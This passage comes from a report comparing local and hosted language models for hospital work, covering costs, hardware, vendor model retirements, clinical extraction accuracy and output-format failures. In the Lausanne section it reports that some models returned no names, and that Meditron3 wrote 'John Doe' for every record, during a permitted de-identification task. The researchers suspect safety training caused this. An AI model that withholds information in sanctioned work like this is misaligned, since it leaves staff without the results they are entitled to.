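A hospital that buys a card also risks hosted prices falling before it recovers the cost. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to the announcement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced lower prices of $0.20 and $1.20 from 30 July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI to justify its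 prices. By September, GPT-6 Luna cost half the reduced GPT-5.6 Luna price or less.

The note in the example would have cost $0.0038 in June, eleven times the September price. A hospital that counted only the cost of the card would have calculated a break-even point of 74,000 notes a month in June and 902,000 in September. Top models have become cheaper more slowly. The price of Anthropic's fell by 20% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

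### How many tokens a model uses

A model that writes more text costs more to run because it uses the GPU for longer. In *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues estimated this cost by pricing H100 time at $2 an hour. GLM 4.7, the best open-weight model on the questions with checkable answers, cost $0.0077 per question. That was more than the cheapest of the leading proprietary models, even though proprietary prices include the provider's profit.

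Much of the difference came from the length of the models' reasoning. GLM 4.7 used about 2,700 tokens per question, more than five times as many as GPT-5.2, but scored slightly lower. Long reasoning also made Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview cost about ten times as much per question as the other proprietary models.

The comparison depends on the GPU's rental price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists an Amazon price of $5.97 per H100-hour, at which GLM 4.7 would cost about 2.3 cents per question. But Warner and colleagues didn't have time to tune vLLM for every model, so a hospital that tunes its own server may pay less than they estimated.

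Models of the same size can differ greatly in cost. MiroThinker 1.5, with 30 billion parameters, needed 226 H100-hours for the full set of questions, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B needed 29 and scored higher. MiroThinker reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens on 13% of its answers. Choosing a model that reasons briefly can therefore save more than buying a cheaper GPU. In the worked example, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would also raise the cost of Astra, a hosted model, from 2.8 to 6.8 cents per note.

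### A radiology model with a break-even of 900 reports

Mansuri and colleagues report a result much more favourable to local models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, to classify bleeding inside the skull as recent or old from head-scan reports, and it matched GPT-4o's accuracy. They estimated the local cost at $0.00016 per report, against $0.0024 for GPT-4o at the standard price and $0.0012 at the discounted batch price. Preparing the model cost about $6, with $4.88 going to GPT-4o's labelling of 2,000 training reports and $1.17 to the training run. They calculated that the local model would break even at about 900 reports a year against the standard price and 1,900 against the batch price.

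These volumes are low because the calculation treats only the $6 as a fixed cost. It spreads the price of the $8,000 card across the reports, assuming the card runs 4,000 hours a year. At 4,500 reports an hour, that is 18 million reports a year. Processing 900 reports would take only 12 minutes. The estimate is reasonable for a hospital adding this task to a card it already keeps busy. A hospital that buys the card for this task alone would need to process about 1.1 million reports a year to recover the price, not counting staff costs.

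The comparison also depends on GPT-4o's price. OpenAI now recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna. At the study's average of 808 input and 42 output tokens, Luna would cost about $0.00010 per report, less than the local model. Luna might use more tokens or make more errors on this task, so a hospital would have to test it before relying on that figure.

### Hardware prices and response times

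A cheaper machine can be much slower, even if it has enough memory. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits, on an office task that involved checking invoices against a database. A task took 7.3 seconds on average on an RTX A6000 (about $10,000) and 60.0 seconds on an Apple M3 Max (about $4,000), even though the Apple machine had twice as much memory (96 GB).

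Taking 60 seconds per letter is acceptable for a clinic that processes 200 letters overnight, since the whole batch takes less than three and a half hours, but it is too slow for a doctor waiting at a screen. If both machines are always busy and last three years, the one that is cheaper to buy also costs about three times as much per task.

A smaller model isn't always faster. On the M3 Max, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took 85.9 seconds per task, longer than the 14-billion version, because it often repeated steps without finishing. A local model also isn't necessarily faster than a hosted one. On the A6000, the 32-billion version completed every task and took 13.9 seconds per task, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini took 7.6 seconds, including network time.

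Larger open-weight models need far more expensive hardware. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), one H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. Eight H100s, the most that Warner and colleagues used for a single model, would cost at least $200,000, not including the server. Spread over three years, that is about $5,600 a month. To pay for the cards alone, the hospital would need to process about 200,000 notes a month locally instead of with Astra.

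A small card can also limit what the hospital can do. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, used a 24 GB card to run and train two 7-billion-parameter models. The models' context windows and the card's memory limited them to admissions with notes totaling 7,600 tokens or fewer, which excluded more than half of their 47,006 admissions. Each training run occupied the card for nearly four days.

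### Testing, and models that the vendor withdraws

Price comparisons usually omit the work of checking that a model is accurate enough to use. In the study by Mansuri and colleagues, three senior radiologists each labelled 100 test reports. Residents labelled another 100, which a senior radiologist then checked. That makes 500 readings, not counting the work of resolving disagreements. If each reading took two minutes and labour cost $100 an hour, the readings would take about 17 hours and cost about $1,700, compared with $6 for computing.

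Hosted models also need this testing, and need to be tested again whenever the vendor withdraws a version. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, except for safety or compliance reasons, but it gives the notice date for GPT-4o as 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. For customers who buy the model through Microsoft, a reply to Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum gave a deadline of 31 March 2026 for standard deployments.

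Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. The company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in *Medmarks*, on 30 November 2026, and it acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for comparisons. Anthropic's October 2026 API version also rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, so a program that set it to zero for more consistent answers has to be changed.

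When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions fine-tuned from it. It has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

A local model file does not change unless the hospital replaces it. Updates to the serving software can still change the answers, but the hospital chooses when to install them and can test them first. This stability is most valuable in a study or registry that runs for years, where a change of model could look like a change in the patients, and less valuable in a service that would benefit from better models as they appear. In either case, the hospital can reuse its labelled reports, so later tests cost much less than the first.

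### The cost of errors

A small difference in accuracy can outweigh the difference in price. If a local model makes one more error per hundred notes than Astra, and a staff member paid $80 an hour needs two minutes to correct each one, each additional error costs $2.67, or 2.7 cents when averaged over all the notes. Astra charges 2.8 cents per note, so the additional errors cancel almost the entire saving, even before the hospital pays for the card.

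The same calculation can favour the local model if fine-tuning makes it more accurate than the hosted one. It can also justify paying for Astra instead of Luna, since one fewer error per hundred notes would save nearly as much as the difference in price.

Two minutes per correction is realistic only for errors that someone notices. A program can detect a missing bracket and run the note again for a fraction of a cent, but a wrong tumour stage in valid JSON goes straight into the registry, and correcting it may mean rereading every report from the same period.

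## How accurately local models read clinical text

Off-the-shelf local models can copy a clearly stated fact out of a medical report about as accurately as the hosted models of 2024 and early 2025. They do much worse when they have to find every item of a certain kind in a long letter or judge what caused a symptom. Results also depend on how researchers word the question, score the answer and decide which answer is right, so studies of similar models can reach opposite conclusions.

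### Yes-or-no questions

Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, asked twelve models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 English notes. The notes came from Stanford's clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. Ten of the models were hosted, and the researchers ran the other two, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on their own hardware. Three lung specialists answered the questions separately and then agreed on the right answers.

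Of the local models, gpt-oss-120b was right 97.5% of the time and gpt-oss-20b was right 97.0% of the time. The best hosted model, OpenAI's o1, scored 97.3%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 95.5%. The specialists' first answers averaged 96.2%. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored only 90.6%, but the researchers had refined their prompts on GPT-4o, which may have put other companies' models at a disadvantage.

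Almost every model could identify whether a patient had sarcoidosis, which doctors usually confirm with a biopsy and record clearly. Models were generally 80% to 90% accurate at identifying whether breathing symptoms had worsened. In some notes, doctors recorded more coughing in the history but described the patient as stable in the plan, often because they had copied old text forward.

Accuracy also fell when the question had more possible answers. Accuracy in choosing among seven categories of lung disease was 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 88.0% for gpt-oss-20b.

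### Fixed fields in pathology and radiology reports

A cancer registry needs several items from each report. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025) had models extract eleven items from each of 579 prostate cancer reports, including tumour stage and the number of lymph nodes examined. The models read the reports, which came from University Hospital Cologne, in the original German and in machine-translated English. The table shows the share of items each model extracted correctly when given a plain instruction and no examples.

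| Model | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (hosted) | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 91% | 83% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 59% | 65% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 48% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, 4-bit, on a laptop | 76% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, 4-bit, on a laptop | 69% | 59% |

The larger Llama 3 matched GPT-4, but it ran on four data-centre GPUs. The version that fits on a workstation GPU was 7 points behind GPT-4 in English and 14 behind in German. These gaps grow when a registry needs every item in a patient's record to be correct. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per item gets all eleven items right for about 72% of patients, compared with about 35% for a model with 91% accuracy.

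Models sometimes confused codes that look alike, such as pN1, which means that the cancer has spread to lymph nodes, and Pn1, which means that it has grown along a nerve. Grothey and colleagues also gave the models ten reports without cancer, where "not mentioned" was the only correct answer. GPT-4 invented no values, while Llama 3 invented one in 2% of answers in its 70-billion-parameter version and 6% in its 8-billion-parameter version.

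*A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (2026) reports similar accuracy in Hungarian, a language with far less training text than English or German. CIDER runs Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on a hospital's own servers. The researchers compared its output for 2,073 pathology reports with a database that clinical experts had filled in by hand. The output matched the database on 99.5% of entries for sex, 95.8% for the organ, 95.6% for tumour stage (T stage), 92.4% for lymph node stage (N stage), 87.5% for tissue type and 78.1% for tumour size.

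Tumour size was difficult because a report may give several diameters, and the model and the person who filled in the database sometimes chose different ones. Even with a tolerance of 10 millimetres, more than a tenth of the sizes did not match.

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open-weight models on 4,060 reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, the UK and the Czech Republic. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77, as did those with 40 to 150 billion, and larger models averaged 0.78. Models below about 4 billion did much worse, averaging 0.57. For this kind of work, then, a hospital gains little from a server that can run a very large model.

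The next table gives the best result for each set of reports. The last column shows how closely the human raters agreed with one another, where the researchers measured it.

| Reports | Language | Number | Best model (parameters) | Score | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours | Dutch | 289 | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.95 | – |
| Bowel cancer spread to the liver | Dutch | 864 | Llama 4 Maverick (402 billion) | 0.89 | – |
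| Brain scans in dementia care | Dutch | 948 | Llama 4 Maverick (402 billion) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma | Dutch | 1,252 | Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | English | 300 | Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Sarcoma | Czech | 80 | DeepSeek R1 (685 billion) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | Dutch | 327 | DeepSeek R1 (685 billion) | 0.70 | 0.68 |

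Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that these models perform comparably to experts, but they scored each model against the raters' final consensus and each rater against the other raters, so the last two columns measure different things. If two raters are each right 87% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on only about 76% of answers. A model that scores 0.81 against the consensus could therefore still be less accurate than either rater.

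The scores are also somewhat inflated. For each model, the researchers picked the best of six prompts using the same reports they scored it on. They scored free-text fields by closeness of meaning, so a nearly right answer got most of the credit.

### Questions about a whole patient record

A patient's record may cover decades, much more than a pathology report on one specimen. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 local models the complete breast cancer records of 183 patients, each up to about 27,000 tokens long, and asked 1,664 questions. The prompts listed the permitted answers.

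Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 95.3% correctly. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, scored 95.1%. Quantised to 4 bits, it scored 94.1% and used at most 20.5 GB of memory, so it would fit on a 24 GB workstation card. The smaller models varied widely. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 91.1%, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 79.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 50.4%, only 5 points above a simple text search at 45.4%.

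The hardest question was whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery, which requires comparing dates in different parts of the record. The models' accuracy on it ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%.

The automatic grader marked 78 of the best model's answers wrong. An oncologist reviewed them and judged 48 to be clinically significant errors (2.9% of all answers) and 15 to be correct. In 16 cases, the model answered a question correctly but made a clinically significant error when the same question was worded differently.

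### Numbers, categories and lists

Local models are better at copying numbers than at finding and labelling every term of a given kind. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction in Resource-Constrained Settings* (Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on DRAGON, a benchmark of 28 tasks built from 28,824 Dutch medical reports. On the six tasks with numerical answers, such as the size of a lesion, the best four models averaged 0.97 out of 1. They averaged 0.84 on yes-or-no classification, where guessing would score 0.5. On the four tasks that required finding and labelling terms, no model had an F1 score above 0.47.

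The benchmark's organisers supply a comparison model based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that labels text instead of writing it. They trained it on all 28 tasks, and it averaged 0.819. The best model without this training, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.760, and three models with 14 billion parameters scored between 0.744 and 0.751. Llama 3.3 beat RoBERTa on all six numerical tasks and lost on all four labelling tasks. Those four require a label for every token, which is an awkward format for a model that writes text, so some of the loss may come from converting its answers into labels.

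Small models can misread numbers when people write them irregularly. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues, 2026) compared Mistral 7B with hand-written search patterns on 1,000 German notes that Austrian diabetes patients had sent to their care team. The table shows the F1 score for detecting each kind of information.

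| Information in the note | Mistral 7B | Hand-written patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Any physical activity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Type of activity | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Duration | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Distance | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Heart rate | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The abstract reports a minimum F1 of 0.84 for both methods, which doesn't match these figures. Most of Mistral's errors were false additions. It read "6, 73 Km" as 673 kilometres, and it recorded "driving" as exercise when a patient wrote about leaving for a short holiday. The patterns took longer to develop than the prompts and might work less well on notes from another app, but they ran on an ordinary laptop processor.

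The researchers tried GPT-4.1 only on 100 synthetic notes, because they did not want to send patient text to a company. It identified 18 of the 24 activity types, while Mistral identified 20 and the patterns 22. Mistral had written the notes, and the prompts were the ones that worked best for Mistral, so the result is weak evidence of how the two models compare.

### Seven tasks on French hospital records

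The least favourable results for small models come from Lausanne University Hospital. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion), Falcon3 (10 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and two medically trained models, Meditron3-Phi4 (14 billion) and Meditron3 (8 billion). All six received instructions without examples.

| Task | Test material | Best result | Worst result |
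|---|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 discharge letters | F1 99.8% (Llama 3.1) | F1 76.1% (Meditron3-Phi4) |
| Find identifiers | 3,687 records | F1 0.34 (three models) | F1 0.00 (Meditron3) |
| Find side effects of immune therapy | 400 oncology letters | F1 0.35 (Phi-4) | F1 0.17 (Meditron3) |
| Translate into English | 20 letters | invented content in none (Mistral Small) | invented content in 11 (Meditron3-Phi4) |
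| Summarise for doctors | 40 letters | word-overlap score 0.169 (Llama 3.1) | 0.107 (Falcon3) |
| Rewrite for patients | 14 letters | clinicians dissatisfied with readability | clinicians very dissatisfied with tone |
| Suggest diagnosis and treatment | 10 neurology cases | no model rated satisfactory on any criterion | mostly "dissatisfied" to "neutral" |

For the first task, the team inserted two sentences, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", into half of the letters, one a quarter of the way through and the other at three quarters. The models then had to give the dinosaur's colour, which required connecting two facts that were far apart. However, a purple dinosaur stands out in a discharge letter far more than a drug dose does. The near-perfect scores show that the models could use the whole letter, but they show little about how well the models understood its medical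 content.

Identifiers were much harder for the language models. Mistral Small scored 0.33 and the best three models scored 0.34, while a French version of RoBERTa that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 0.94. The language models' overall scores match the sum of seven category scores divided by eight. The gap is still large when the sum is divided by seven, which gives about 0.39 for the best model and 0.90 for RoBERTa.

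The results by category suggest that poor reading was not the only cause. Falcon3 had an F1 of 0.90 for dates and 0.87 for times, but 0.00 for names. Four other models also scored 0.00 for names, while Mistral Small scored 0.84. Meditron3 gave the name "John Doe" for every record. The team suspects that safety training taught the model to avoid revealing real names, but they had no version without that training for comparison. Because these models find dates well, their zero scores for names suggest either a systematic problem of this kind or answers in an unusable form. A hospital could not use these five models with these prompts to remove names.

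On side effects, Phi-4 scored 0.67 for pancreatitis and 0.54 for colitis, but only 0.09 for joint and muscle problems and 0.11 for neurological ones. One likely reason is that joint, muscle and neurological symptoms have many causes. A model that finds joint pain in a letter still has to work out whether the cancer treatment caused it.

The translations were better, and clinicians were satisfied with those from Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. They rated Phi-4's as neutral, although Phi-4 scored highest on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. The team traced Meditron3-Phi4's poor translations to its medical training, which had limited its answers to 1,000 tokens.

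The evidence on summaries is weak because no clinician read them. The team scored them with ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. Clinicians did read the letters rewritten for patients. They rated the letters' diagnostic accuracy and safety as neutral to satisfactory but were dissatisfied with their readability. None of the models' letters scored as easier to read than the originals on a readability formula.

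For decision support, three clinicians rated the diagnoses and treatments that six local models suggested for ten cases, based on examination notes and test results. The ratings show that none of the models was ready for this work. Ten cases are too few to rank the models, and the only significant difference was that Mistral Small's treatments were more accurate than Meditron3's. The team tested no hosted model, so the results don't show whether a larger one would have satisfied the clinicians. The team cites earlier work in which even GPT-4 invented or omitted important details in about 40% of discharge summaries.

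### Rankings by model size

Warner and colleagues included more recent hosted models in *Medmarks*. They ranked models by a weighted win rate, which can combine benchmarks that use different scores. The table gives the average for each size class on the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers.

| Size class | Example | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.373 |
| Small | Qwen3 14B Thinking | 0.455 |
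| Medium | Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking | 0.502 |
| Large | GLM 4.7 | 0.546 |
| Proprietary | GPT-5.2 | 0.645 |

Models from the first three classes fit on a workstation graphics card. Some of them score well above their class average. Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, for example, scored 0.564, which is higher than the average for large models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 0.663, and the best open-weight model, GLM 4.7, came sixth with 0.620.

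The gap was wider on open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions, where other language models graded the answers. GPT-5.2 scored 0.639 on these tasks and Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking scored 0.413, although the comparison covered only twelve models.

Many of these benchmarks test medical knowledge with exam questions, so they reveal little about how well models read records. LongHealth is an exception, with questions about long patient documents. Large models scored 0.87 on it and tiny ones 0.57 to 0.70. On MedXpertQA, the hardest exam, large models averaged only about 0.29.

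### Why the studies disagree

The choice of score explains part of the contrast between 97% in Stanford and 0.35 in Lausanne. Accuracy gives credit for every correct "no", and F1 does not. The Lausanne task involved 12 possible side effects in 400 letters, or 4,800 yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 240 of the true answers are "yes", and a model finds 120 of them but also reports 320 side effects that did not occur:

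- precision = 120 / 440 = 0.27
- recall = 120 / 240 = 0.50
- F1 = 2 × 0.27 × 0.50 / (0.27 + 0.50) = 0.35
- accuracy = (4,800 − 120 − 320) / 4,800 = 91%

The same answers would score well in one paper and very poorly in another because the papers use different scoring methods. But scoring can't explain the whole difference in results, since gpt-oss-20b also had an F1 of 0.955 on the Stanford questions.

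Those questions had an easier format because the model chose from a short list, so it couldn't misspell an answer or return half of it. When a model has to list every name in a letter, it can miss some, add others or write them in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise.

The studies also used different prompts. Chen and colleagues wrote detailed rules for each question, such as which findings count as lung disease, and revised them until GPT-4o made no mistakes on ten practice notes. The Lausanne team gave no examples and expects that adding some would help. In the 15-model study, the best prompts split the task into smaller questions and raised scores by about 13% on average over a plain instruction.

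#### Document length and language

In the Finnish study, accuracy was lower on longer records, though only slightly for the best models. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 96.3% on the shortest quarter of records to 94.7% on the longest, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. The longest records also belonged to different patients, who may have had more complicated histories.

The language of the text affects weaker models most. In Cologne, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 8 points less accurate in German than in English, while the 70-billion version was equally accurate in both. Models trained specifically for Finnish did no better than general models of similar size, and their short context windows cut off the longest records.

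Translating reports into English before analysis may not help. When Builtjes and colleagues had models translate Dutch reports before answering, Phi-4's average fell from 0.751 to 0.533 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.588 to 0.337. Translation caused no such loss in Cologne, but the English reports there came from DeepL, a specialised online translation service, so a hospital that copied this method would send its text outside its own systems.

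#### Model generation and serving software

A newer model can be more accurate than a larger, older one. On the English reports from Cologne, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was 32 points more accurate than Llama 2 with 70 billion. Many of Llama 2's errors were incorrectly formatted answers. A hospital that gave up on a local model in 2023 therefore learned little about the models it could run now.

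The studies also found different effects from quantisation. In Cologne, Grothey and colleagues saw the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in English fall from 91% to 69% when they moved from 16 bits to 4. The Finnish team saw much smaller losses at 4 bits, of 0.2 points for Gemma 3 27B and 7.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The lower precision may not account for the whole drop in Cologne, because the researchers also switched from a server to a laptop, changed the serving software to Ollama and turned on its JSON mode.

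The software used to run a model can strongly affect its results. In a Finnish study by Saukkoriipi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. Since 8 bits preserve more of the original values than 4, the drop was probably caused by how the software handled the 8-bit version. The team also had to exclude gpt-oss-20b because it needed more than 160 GB of memory in their setup, although the Stanford team ran it on a single data-centre card with vLLM.

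#### Errors in the reference answers

Every accuracy figure assumes that the reference answers are right. The database used to test CIDER had no T stage for 1,136 of the 2,073 reports, and the researchers left those reports out of the accuracy figure for that field. CIDER returned a stage for 713 of them. About 98% of the T stages it returned would be right if people had overlooked all 713, but only about 54% if all 713 were made up. The true figure is probably much closer to 98%, but nobody has checked those 713 stages.

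Other disagreements with the database came from answers that were more precise than its entries. The researchers counted "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" as an error where the database had "adenocarcinoma", which makes the system look less accurate than it is.

Leaving out doubtful answers makes models appear more accurate. In the Finnish study, one oncologist answered 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and gave different answers to 242 of them. The researchers dropped those questions, which removed unreliable labels but also many of the cases that are hard for anyone. The models' 95% score therefore applies to the clearer questions.

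On some tasks, people disagree so much that no model could score well. For one DRAGON task, identifying where a cancer started, the annotators' agreement was 0.333, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Annotators in the Austrian study had an F1 agreement of only 0.52 when deciding whether a patient's note corrected an existing exercise entry or described a new one.

### Comparisons with outdated hosted models

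Most of the hosted models in these studies are now old. The Cologne team used a preview version of GPT-4 in January and February 2024. The Stanford team ran its hosted models in February and March 2025 but ran its local models after their release that August, so the local models had the advantage of being several months newer. Wiesmüller and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The CIDER, DRAGON, Finnish, Lausanne and 15-model studies tested no hosted models.

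*Medmarks* is the most recent comparison and includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer hosted models can improve only slightly on simple extraction, because GPT-4 already got 98% of the items right in Cologne. There is far more room for improvement on side effects, summaries and treatment suggestions, but these studies don't directly compare a small local model with a current hosted one on those tasks.

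Many of the local models tested are old. The Lausanne team published in 2026, but its version of Mistral Small dates from January 2025 and its Llama 3.1 from 2024. The Finnish results suggest that newer models might do better, since Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters beat Llama 3.1 with 8 billion by 11 points while using about half the memory.

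## Failures to follow instructions and output formats

Some low scores in clinical tests come from answers that a program could not use, even though the model may have found the right fact. The zero scores for finding names in the Lausanne tests may be an example. A hospital needs to know whether a model misread the text or only broke the format, because a different prompt or setting can often fix formatting but helps much less with misreading.

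### Seven kinds of failure

Suppose a cancer registry asks a model for JSON with two fields. The `stage` field must be pT1, pT2, pT3, pT4 or "not stated". The `metastasis` field must be "yes" only if a biopsy has confirmed that the cancer has spread, and "no" otherwise. The patient's report describes a pT2 tumour and a suspicious spot on the liver that nobody has biopsied, so the right answer is `{"stage": "pT2", "metastasis": "no"}`. The table shows how a model could fail.

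| Failure | Example of output | Can a program detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prose | `Here is the result: {"stage": "pT2", "metastasis": "no"}` | Yes, and it can usually cut the prose |
| Broken JSON | `{"stage": pT2, "metastasis": "no"}` | Yes, the quotation marks around pT2 are missing |
| Missing or invented field | `{"stage": "pT2", "liver": "suspicious"}` | Yes, by comparing the fields with the schema |
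| Value outside the permitted list | `{"stage": "Stage II", "metastasis": "no"}` | Yes, in the same way |
| Skipped condition | `{"stage": "pT2", "metastasis": "yes"}` | No |
| Wrong language | `{"stage": "pT2", "metastasis": "nein"}` | Yes here, but not in a free-text field without a separate language check |
| No usable answer | `Please consult an oncologist.` | Yes |

The skipped condition is the most dangerous of these, because the output is valid but records a metastasis that the patient may not have. Extra prose is the least serious, because it causes an error only if the registry's program passes the whole answer to a JSON parser without first looking for the opening brace.

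### Separating format from knowledge

A simple formula separates the two problems:

usable accuracy = share of valid outputs × accuracy among valid outputs

Suppose model A reads reports better than model B but breaks the format more often. Each model processes 1,000 reports.

| | Valid outputs | Accuracy among valid outputs | Usable accuracy | Right | Wrong | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
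| Model A | 80% | 95% | 76.0% | 760 | 40 | 200 |
| Model B | 98% | 85% | 83.3% | 833 | 147 | 20 |

If the registry files every valid output, it gets more right answers from model B, but also 147 wrong ones, compared with 40 from model A, and nothing marks them as wrong. The program can flag all 200 of model A's unusable outputs for a person to handle. Model A may become the better choice if software can force valid output or a retry succeeds.

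Model A would probably be less accurate on those 200 reports than the 95% it achieved on valid outputs, because long or confusing reports may be more likely to lead to both broken output and wrong answers.

### The same exam questions in five wordings

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) counted unusable answers separately from wrong ones. The study used 200 questions from each of three public tests: MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and PubMedQA, which asks for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" answer to a question about a research abstract.

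Each question went to five small models in five wordings: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, a role-play version that told the model it was a physician taking an exam, and a direct version with almost no framing. The models ran in Ollama on a CPU, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10 tokens per answer. A program looked for the first standalone letter from A to D, or the first "yes", "no" or "maybe". If it found none, the answer counted as unusable.

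The last two columns of the table are averages over the five wordings, calculated from the published results.

| Model (parameters) | Unusable, MedQA | Unusable, MedMCQA | Unusable, PubMedQA | MedQA: right among all answers | MedQA: right among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 45.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 37.0% | 37.8% |
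| Mistral (7 billion) | 4.7% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 10.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 41.2% | 46.0% |
| Meditron (7 billion) | 22.8% | 22.4% | 99.0% | 23.7% | 30.7% |

Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 were right equally often when their MedQA answers were usable, so Phi-3 Mini's lower overall score came entirely from its unusable answers. Mistral 7B produced more unusable answers than two models less than half its size, so size did not predict which models would follow the format.

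Gemma 2 almost always followed the format but was right less often than the other general models. On 77 of the 200 MedQA questions, it chose the same wrong option for all five wordings, so a doctor who rephrased the question to check the answer would have seen the same error again.

Hariprasad acknowledges that the 10-token limit contributed to the failure rates by cutting answers short. In one published example, Gemma 2's answer to the role-play wording stopped partway through the name of a drug, at "The correct answer is **(D) Propran". This answer counted because the letter came before the cutoff, but a slightly longer opening would have made it unusable. The rule for finding answers could also have hidden some failures, because it would have counted a sentence beginning "A patient with" as option A.

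Phi-3 Mini scored 48.0% on MedQA with the direct wording but 26.5% with the role-play wording. Hariprasad concludes that role-play prompts lower accuracy across all the models and tests, and advises against them in healthcare. But Llama 3.2 got its best PubMedQA score, 65.0%, with role-play. The formal wording also gave the model a role ("You are a medical expert"), and Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5% with it. In the published examples, only the role-play wording does not explicitly ask for just the answer letter, and this omission may explain more of the drop than the role does.

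### A medical model without instruction tuning

Meditron-7B, which had a 99% failure rate on PubMedQA, was never trained to follow instructions, so its result doesn't show that medical training makes a model worse at following them. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, made the model by training Llama 2 further on medical papers and guidelines. EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* describes it as a foundation model without fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Hariprasad knew this and included Meditron as a comparison, to show how a model with medical knowledge but no instruction tuning performs.

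Meditron's failure also doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge to answer. When EPFL fine-tuned Meditron-7B on each test's training questions, it scored 74.4% on PubMedQA and 52.0% on four-option MedQA. EPFL's other method was to put three or five worked examples in the prompt. Hariprasad's prompts had no examples, so Meditron had to continue a document that ended with a question. A single letter or word is only one of many plausible continuations.

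Even Meditron's usable answers on MedQA were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would score 25%. With the original wording, it answered 4.0% of questions correctly, so most of its answers to that wording must have been unusable. Accuracy among valid outputs isn't a pure measure of knowledge either, because a model can produce an answer letter without treating the prompt as a question.

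The serving software may have worsened these failures. Hariprasad ran the models through Ollama, which distributes Meditron-7B with 4-bit parameters and a chat template, although the model has had no chat training. Hariprasad does not identify the exact package.

A hospital should check the model card for instruction tuning before it tests a medical model. The name alone is not a reliable guide, since the later Meditron3 models in the Lausanne tests were instruction-tuned.

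### Clinical notes as JSON, YAML and XML

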